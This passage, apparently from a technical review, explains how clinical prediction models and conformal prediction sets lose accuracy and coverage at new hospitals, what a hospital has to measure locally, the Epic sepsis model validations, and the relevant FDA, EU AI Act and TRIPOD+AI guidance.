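Ulmer and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted death in the groups left out of training. The table gives the results for an ordinary network, which had an AUC of 0.847 on familiar Boston patients.

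| Group left out of training | Did the scores recognise it? | AUC for death |
|---|---|---|
| The other database | Best with density models | 0.87 |
| Newborns at Boston | Yes | About 0.35 |
| Elective admissions at Boston | No | 0.88 |
| Emergency admissions at Boston | Hardly better than chance | 0.74 |

The network worked as well on the other database as on the one it was trained on, even though the two hardly overlapped when the researchers plotted them together. A hospital that refused to use the network on any unfamiliar patient would have lost a useful model. The emergency admissions are the more dangerous case, because the network did worse on them and its uncertainty estimates gave almost no warning. Part of that drop may come from a smaller training set, since that network was trained on elective patients, who made up only about 13% of the Boston data.

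*CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to changes in scanner settings. This benchmark for cancer survival models measures both how such changes affect the predictions and how easily detectors recognise the altered scans.

A harmless change can make a detector flag every scan. Suppose hospital B's machine stores images with a different contrast, and the classifier corrects the contrast before analysing them. A detector that uses the uncorrected images would flag all of B's scans, even though the classifier's answers are unchanged. The same would happen if the detector used the text header stored with each scan and B's machine wrote a different model name there.

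A change in the definition of the disease makes some answers wrong without changing the X-rays. Every distance, density and batch test therefore gives the same result as before. The local fit check also fails to detect the change, because it compares the classifier's answers with A's labels.

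## Do prediction sets with a coverage guarantee keep it at a new hospital?

The guarantee applies only to patients who are interchangeable with those used for calibration, so it often fails at a new hospital. A hospital can restore it by calibrating on its own labelled patients, but if the classifier does badly there, most sets will contain too many labels to be useful.

### How a set is made

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels. The coverage is the share of patients whose set contains the true label. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and some labelled calibration patients who played no part in the training. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 90%, it works like this:

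1. Give each calibration patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to her true label.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, q. For n patients, the rank is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
3. For a new patient, compute the score of every possible label, and return each label whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.6, a label needs a probability of at least 0.4 to enter the set. An X-ray with a 95% predicted risk of pneumothorax gets the set {pneumothorax}, and one with a 55% predicted risk gets both labels. With fewer than nine calibration patients, the required rank is higher than n, so the method returns every label for every patient.

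The guarantee rests on exchangeability. Random variables are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same in whatever order one lists them. Independent draws from a single distribution always meet this condition. Add the new patient's score for her true label to the 99 calibration scores, and suppose that all 100 are exchangeable and that no two are equal. Then:

- her set contains the true label exactly when her score is at most q;
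- her score is at most q exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of the 100;
- each of the 100 ranks is equally likely to be hers, so the probability is 90/100.

Ties can only raise the coverage. The argument works for any classifier, however bad, because a bad classifier gets high calibration scores, which raise the cut-off and enlarge the sets.

### What the 90% is an average of

The guaranteed 90% coverage is partly an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital usually calibrates once and keeps the cut-off. With 99 calibration patients, coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across calibration sets, and about 6% of sets give less than 85%. With 1,000 patients, the standard deviation is about 1 point. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) demonstrated this variation on images of colon tissue, with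 calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theory implies, but a hospital with an unlucky small set could get coverage below 85%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over patients, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested prediction sets on photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target only because coverage of ordinary moles was above it. Coverage was below the target for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

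Intensive care records give a more extreme example. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted death in hospital from the first day's data at 82 hospitals. With boosted trees and a 90% coverage target, the sets contained the true outcome for 97% of survivors but only about 16% of the patients who died. Overall coverage was still 89.5% because only 8% to 11% of patients died.

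The usual remedy is class-wise (or Mondrian) calibration, which computes a separate cut-off for each label from the calibration patients who have that label. This raised coverage of deaths to 90%, but a quarter of patients then got both labels, compared with none before.

The 16% coverage of deaths doesn't mean that the model ranked patients badly. When You et al. multiplied every patient's odds of death by 4 and recalibrated, that coverage rose to 59%, although the AUC and the overall coverage hardly moved. A correction for prevalence also multiplies the odds by a constant, so it can change which patients are covered, but temperature scaling followed by recalibration leaves every prediction set in a two-label task unchanged.

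### Using out-of-bag scores

A random forest does not need separate calibration patients. Developers can score each training patient using only the trees that were not trained on that patient, then set the cut-off from those scores. *Conformal prediction for frequency-severity modeling* (2023) credits Johansson and colleagues with the first study of this method.

The proof above no longer applies exactly, because the scores are not exchangeable. In a forest of 500 trees, each training patient's score is an average over about 184 trees, but the new patient's is an average over all 500 and so is less noisy.

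*Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (2019) describes a version that compares the new patient with each training patient in turn, using only trees that saw neither. With 99 training patients, it drops a label if the new patient's score for that label is the higher one in at least 90 of the 99 comparisons. The guarantee for this version is weaker. Among all 100 patients, call someone odd if the score for her true label is higher than the other patient's in at least 90 of her 99 comparisons, which leaves at most 9 where it isn't. Any comparison between two odd patients uses up one of those 9 for at least one of them. Among k odd patients there are k(k − 1)/2 such comparisons, so k(k − 1)/2 can't exceed 9k, and k is at most 19. The new patient is as likely to be odd as anyone else, so coverage is at least 81% instead of 90%. (This requires a small adjustment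 to how the software draws the trees, so that it treats all 100 patients alike.)

In practice, out-of-bag sets often exceed their target coverage. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* compared them with ordinary split conformal sets on 4,900 chest images, allowing a 10% error rate. The out-of-bag sets missed the true label in 7.8% of cases and the split conformal sets in 10.0%. The paper warns that this result from one dataset doesn't establish a guarantee.

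### How a new hospital breaks the guarantee

Coverage changes whenever the true label's score exceeds q more or less often than before. Suppose 10% of hospital A's patients have a disease, and the sets include the true label for 45% of them and 95% of the healthy patients. Overall coverage is 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 95%, or 90%. At hospital B, 40% of patients have the disease and each class looks the same as at A, so coverage is 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 95%, or 75%. A new scanner can also lower coverage within each class. If B's radiologists define the disease differently, coverage changes even though the images and the sets are identical.

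Mehrtens and colleagues showed the first two effects on microscope images of lymph nodes from five centres. They trained on three centres and calibrated on 1,000 patches. Coverage was on target for new patches from those centres but too low at the other two. It was also too low when they resampled data from the three training centres to change the share of patches with a tumour.

### Prostate biopsies with another scanner, laboratory or tissue type

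Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, ran one of the most detailed tests of prediction sets in medicine. They trained a system to detect cancer on 6,951 digitised biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial and calibrated it on another 837, separately for benign and cancerous tissue. They chose a confidence level of 99.9%.

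Only one prediction set missed the true label across 794 biopsies from other men in the same trial, using the same laboratory and scanners. Without the sets, the system made 14 errors. The sets for 175 biopsies (22%) contained both labels, so those biopsies would need a pathologist.

The calibration set was too small to guarantee 99.9%, however. It contained 366 cancers, and a new cancer from the same source has a 1 in 367 chance of scoring higher than all of them. The guarantee for cancers can therefore be at most about 99.7%, unless every set includes "cancer". The standard rule needs at least 999 calibration biopsies of each class for a 99.9% guarantee.

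To isolate the effect of the scanner, Olsson and colleagues trained a version on images from one scanner only and tested it on 449 slides scanned on both that machine and another. The guarantee held on the scanner used for training. On the second scanner, the sets missed the true label more often than the guarantee allows at every confidence level. The slides and diagnoses were the same, so the change of scanner must have been responsible.

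The guarantee also failed on 330 biopsies from another Stockholm laboratory and on 1,220 from a Norwegian hospital, both of which used different scanners. A statistical test that compared the system's predictions with those on the calibration set needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, 10 for the other Stockholm laboratory and 12 for the Norwegian hospital. Some of the difference at these two sites may reflect the mix of patients, since 56% of the calibration biopsies were benign, compared with 33% and 71% at the two sites.

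The last test used 179 biopsies of unusual tissue, such as rare cancers and harmless growths that look like cancer. The system alone got 44 wrong. With the sets, there were only 3 errors, but 143 biopsies (80%) got both labels. The error rate of 1.7% was still 17 times the tolerated rate. The sets also never identified a biopsy as benign. Of the 108 benign biopsies, 106 got both labels and 2 got only "cancer", although the system alone had classified 74 of them correctly.

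### Coverage and set size in newer tests

| What the sets predict | Tested on | Target | Coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care, boosted trees | Other hospitals | 90% | 89.5% | 0.95 |
| Death in intensive care, logistic regression | Other units of one hospital | 90% | 88.1% | 1.29 |
| Retinal disease | Second dataset | 95% | 92.1% | 1.02 |
| Retinal disease | Third dataset | 95% | 75.4% | 1.04 |
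| Subtype of pancreatic cancer | Another patient cohort | 95% | 84.7% | 0.88–0.99 |
| Chronic kidney disease, logistic regression | Intensive care patients | 90% | About 24% | 1.00 |

The first two rows are from You and colleagues. The retinal results are for one small network in *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, where the target coverage appears to have been 95%. The pancreatic result is from *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*.

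The kidney result comes from a small illustrative test in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, but it shows why set size alone is misleading. Every set had a single label, and about three quarters of those labels were wrong. Small sets at a new hospital may only mean that the classifier is as confident there as it was at home.

Each figure in the first row pools patients from about 16 test hospitals, after calibration on about eight others, so it can hide differences between hospitals. Coverage of 80% at one hospital and 100% at another would also average 90%. You et al. found signs of such differences when they divided patients by whether their records contained a particular measurement, such as urine output, and calibrated the two groups separately. In the pooled data from several hospitals, separate calibration brought the group with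 worse coverage 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points closer to 90%, depending on the model. Within individual hospitals, the average gain was less than half a point for logistic regression and almost nothing for a neural network. Boosted trees had a small average loss, which could be due to chance.

### Repairing the guarantee, and what it costs

Under covariate shift, developers can weight the calibration scores in the same way as out-of-bag errors. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that the guarantee then holds at B. With w(x) = P_B(x)/P_A(x), the cut-off for a new patient is the smallest t for which

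Σ w(xᵢ), over calibration patients with scores up to t, ≥ 0.9 × [Σ w(xᵢ) over all calibration patients + w(x_new)]

If the new patient's weight is more than a ninth of the calibration patients' total, no cut-off is high enough, and her prediction set includes every label. The sets therefore grow for kinds of patients that are common at B and rare at A.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. A simulated covariate shift reduced coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the true weights, and to 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled data.

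Weighting also makes the coverage less predictable, because a few calibration patients carry most of the total weight. A common approximation of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². In the earlier example of two scanners, 900 patients had a weight of 1/3 and 100 had a weight of 7, so the effective sample size was only 200, although there were 1,000 patients.

The wing data had five variables, so its weights were much easier to estimate than weights for X-rays would be. In the pancreatic cancer study, weighting left coverage unchanged at 84.7%, so either the estimated weights were poor or the shift was not purely in the inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar correction for prevalence shift, with weights that depend on the label.

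Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, took a different approach, which allows any kind of shift. Developers fix a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration patient in advance, for example with lower weights for older cases. Then

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes if the new patient and calibration patient i swap places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the patients are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and no coverage is lost. The bound also holds when dᵢ is computed from the scores alone, so a difference between hospitals that doesn't affect the scores does no harm.

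These bounds are difficult to use because nobody knows the distances. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that the total variation distance between two hospitals' distributions is impractical to estimate without their densities. The bounds can also be loose. In the example where prevalence rises from 10% to 40%, the distance between the hospitals is 0.3. Subtracting this from 90% gives a simple lower bound of 60% coverage, while the true coverage is 75%. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also found the total variation bound too weak in general.

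The most dependable repair is to compute a new cut-off from labelled patients at hospital B. The coverage guarantee then holds for B's later patients, whatever the shift was, as long as nothing changes again. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage at their two unfamiliar centres with 1,000 local patches. Class-wise calibration needs enough patients with each label, so at a prevalence of 2%, finding 99 diseased patients requires labelling about 5,000 patients.

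Recalibration raises coverage by enlarging the prediction sets, because it doesn't improve the classifier itself. In the retinal study, calibrating on 10% of the second dataset raised coverage to 95.0%, and the average set grew only from 1.02 to 1.08 labels. On the third dataset, coverage rose from 75.4% to 95.4%, and the average set grew from 1.04 to 1.91 labels. The share of patients there who got a single label fell from 95% to 21%.

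### What two labels or none tell a clinician

In a yes-or-no task, a prediction set contains both labels when the classifier's probabilities don't rule out either at the chosen confidence level. Such a set always includes the correct label but gives the clinician no information about the diagnosis, so someone other than the classifier has to make it. When there are more than two possible labels, a set with several of them can still be informative. When Olsson and colleagues graded cancers on a five-step scale, sets calibrated for 67% or 80% coverage typically contained two of the five grades.

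An empty set is harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues interpret it as a sign that a case is very different from the training data, but none of their 179 unusual biopsies got one. When a yes-or-no task has a single cut-off, an empty set and a two-label set both mean that confidence is low. For example, if an X-ray has a 55% risk of pneumothorax, it gets both labels with a cut-off of 0.6, because each label needs a probability of only 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.3, each label needs at least 0.7, so the same X-ray gets neither. Accurate classifiers tend to have low cut-offs, which is why the boosted trees of You and colleagues gave 4.8% of patients an empty set and no patients both labels. Some developers avoid the confusion with a fixed rule. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer study, replaced every empty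 set with both labels.

These sets therefore flag the same patients as a confidence threshold would and miss the same confident errors, such as the collapsed lung without a chest drain in the earlier example.

Even with 90% coverage, single labels can be right much less than 90% of the time. Mehrtens and colleagues compare two classifiers that both reach 90% coverage. The first gives 80% of patients a correct single label, 10% a wrong one and 10% both labels, so eight in nine of its single labels are right. The second gives 90% of patients both labels and the other 10% a wrong single label, so none of its single labels are right.

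## What must a hospital measure for itself before relying on these estimates?

A hospital needs to measure the classifier's discrimination, calibration and errors on its own patients, using diagnoses it trusts. These measurements usually require at least 100 patients with the disease, and often several times as many. The hospital also has to repeat them, because patients and medical practice change.

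A labelled sample shows how often the classifier agrees with the local diagnosis, whatever causes the disagreements. One cause can be that the hospital defines the disease differently, which unlabelled data can't reveal.

### How many patients the sample needs

If a hospital labels 200 randomly chosen X-rays and the classifier is right about 85% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy extends about 5 percentage points either way, which is precise enough for many purposes. But if 5% of the patients have a pneumothorax, the sample contains only 10 such patients. If the classifier detects 8 of them, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. An AUC of 0.85 from the same sample would be uncertain by about 0.15 either way. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points, the hospital would need about 246 patients with a pneumothorax, or nearly 5,000 X-rays.

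Small samples also give misleading estimates of calibration. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. For patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the studies' estimates of the real risk ranged from about 60% to 100%.

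A common rule is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended a minimum of 100 with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. They propose choosing an acceptable confidence interval width for each performance measure, calculating the sample size required for each, and using the largest.

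*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) applied this method to the covid-19 model and calculated a required sample of 1,056 patients. The calibration slope required the largest sample, with a target interval 0.30 wide. At a deterioration rate of 43%, about 450 of the 1,056 patients would deteriorate. A sample with only 100 patients who deteriorate would give an interval about 0.64 wide, too wide to distinguish a slope of 0.7 from the ideal value of 1.

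These intervals treat the model as fixed, which suits a hospital that installs a finished product. If the vendor refits the model to the hospital's own records, the refitted model is uncertain too. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) separates uncertainty about the model from uncertainty due to the validation sample. In its case study, uncertainty about the model accounted for 12% of the total variance in the Brier score and 78% in the calibration slope. An interval for the slope that included both sources would be about twice as wide as the usual one, and a larger validation sample would narrow it only slightly.

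The choice of patients matters as much as their number. Riley and colleagues advise testing the classifier on patients like those it is meant for, using only the information that would be available when it makes its prediction. Whoever determines the diagnosis should not see the classifier's answer first.

### What to check, and what recalibration can repair

The hospital can start by measuring discrimination, because recalibrating a classifier that can't separate sick patients from healthy ones achieves little. If the classifier's AUC is close to 0.5, the best recalibration gives every patient an estimated risk close to the prevalence.

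| Check, in order | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | The classifier ranks patients poorly | A new or retrained model |
| Calibration intercept | Risks are too high or too low overall | Add a constant to every logit |
| Calibration slope | Risks are too extreme or too close together | Multiply every logit by a constant |
| Errors among high-confidence cases | Confident answers are wrong too often | Recalibration if confidence is too high in general; retraining if the classifier misses a particular kind of case |
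| Errors by scanner and patient group | One group does much worse | Separate recalibration if the ranking within the group is good; otherwise a new model, or no use in that group |

Confident errors should be rare, so a hospital needs to check many cases to find them. If it checks 60 confident answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 answers without an error. Dividing the sample by scanner leaves fewer cases for each estimate. With 50 X-rays from each of four scanners, a measured accuracy of 85% on any one scanner is uncertain by 10 points either way.

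Recalibration needs fewer labels than retraining because it fits only one or two constants. After recalibrating, the hospital should test the classifier on other patients, since any correction looks better on the patients used to fit it. Recalibration alone is not enough if the hospital defines the disease differently from the developers. It can correct the average risk, but the classifier may still rank patients by the developers' definition.

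Even a classifier that passes all these checks may not be worth using. Riley and colleagues recommend also calculating the net benefit, which subtracts the cost of false alarms from the value of true ones:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

Here t is the lowest risk at which the hospital would act. A hospital that would investigate up to nine healthy patients to find one sick one has t = 0.1, so it treats the harm of a false alarm as one ninth of the benefit of a true one.

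### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that recalculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

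Those figures correspond to 843 true alarms and 6,128 false ones. If a hospital is willing to investigate nine patients without sepsis to find one with it, the net benefit is equivalent to finding 162 more cases with no false alarms. If it is willing to investigate only five, the net benefit is negative, and the hospital would do better without the alerts. Both calculations overstate the model's benefit because they count patients whose doctors were already treating them. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

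Much of the fall in AUC probably comes from differences in how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined and timed sepsis, rather than from a failure of the model at a new hospital. Epic identified cases by billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

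A later study at Michigan shows how much the timing of predictions affects measured performance. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a test of the model on 77,000 patients. For the same model at the same hospital, the AUC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those made before a clinician ordered a blood culture. The model apparently picked up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, so its high AUC is little evidence of its value as an early warning.

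Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can refit to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had refitted it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC fell by no more than 0.03.

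The four hospital systems still needed different thresholds. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37, on a scale from 0 to 100. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. At each system's own threshold, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed cases, the sensitivity there is about 42%.

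Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without refitting it at three hospitals near Boston. Using one score per hospitalization, they found an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The second test is closer to what a clinician faces when an alert appears. It is also harder in one respect, because it compares patients at the same point in their stay, so the model can't raise its AUC just by predicting higher risk early in the stay, when most sepsis starts.

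The model also performed worse in older patients. Its AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 among patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases.

Even at a single hospital, a sepsis model's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained model on 198,494 patient visits and found that its performance varied substantially across three standard definitions. Before measuring performance, a hospital therefore has to decide which patients it wants the alerts to find.

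### One external validation or repeated local ones?

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that hospitals should test a model before installing it and at regular intervals afterwards, instead of relying on validation done elsewhere. It suggests starting in silent mode, in which the software records its predictions without showing them to clinicians. The hospital compares the predictions with what happened to the patients, then adjusts the model if necessary.

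Results from other hospitals can leave wide uncertainty about how a model will perform at a new one. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a covid-19 mortality model that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. From those results, the 95% prediction interval for the AUC in a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths could range from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted. Even after 24 validations, the next hospital could not know from these results whether the model's predicted risks would be too high or too low.

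A model's performance also changes over time at the same hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, covering 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. At the start of the study, in 2001, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing error in predicted risk. Recalibration could have corrected most of this error.

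Small hospitals probably still need external validation, although Youssef and colleagues suggest it may not be necessary. A hospital that sees ten cases of a disease a month needs ten months to collect 100, and until then most of its evidence comes from elsewhere. Good results at many different hospitals also make a good result at the next one more likely, though they don't guarantee it.

### Expensive labels, late outcomes and the effects of treatment

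A hospital can label fewer X-rays by checking all those the classifier flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the classifier flags 300 of 5,000 X-rays. Radiologists check all 300 and find 150 true cases, then check a random 500 of the other 4,700 and find 5 more. Scaling those 5 up to all 4,700 gives about 47 missed cases, so the classifier's sensitivity is about 76%. This takes 800 labels instead of 5,000. But the estimate of missed cases depends on just 5 X-rays, so the 95% interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 58% to 91%.

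Some outcomes take months or years to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This can reveal a problem sooner, but the model could keep predicting early deaths well while getting worse at predicting later ones.

Treatment is a harder problem, because acting on a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 10 who do deteriorate. Clinicians treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 40 cases. The hospital then sees only 20 true alarms, so the positive predictive value appears to fall from 40% to 20%, and sensitivity from 80% to 67%. Recalibrating to these outcomes would lower the predicted risks of similar patients in the future, and clinicians might then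 stop giving them the treatment they need.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose estimating how many cases the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, adding 20 cases restores both original figures. Their corrected estimates closely matched the true values in simulations. However, the method requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect and allows only one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for a sepsis model that updates its score all day. Another option is to withhold predictions for randomly chosen patients, but this becomes hard to justify once clinicians rely on the predictions. Testing in silent mode avoids the problem only until the hospital turns on the alerts.

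Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but their sites were already using alerts from the old version.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines require

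The main US guidance on this subject is still a draft and not in force. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends what manufacturers should submit when they seek to market AI-enabled device software. The draft is marked "Not for implementation", and the FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance.

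FDA's related final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it intends to change its software after approval. It is relevant to products that manufacturers expect to update or refit. Like other FDA guidance, it is not legally binding.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, which can include medical devices, to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their use. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. The article sets no minimum accuracy, and a stated figure may apply only to the hospitals where the provider tested the system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

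Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, researchers should explain their sample size and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key groups of patients. They should also report any differences between hospitals that they examined. Wong and colleagues followed the checklist in their sepsis study. But it covers only how researchers report a study, so it doesn't oblige a hospital to carry one out.
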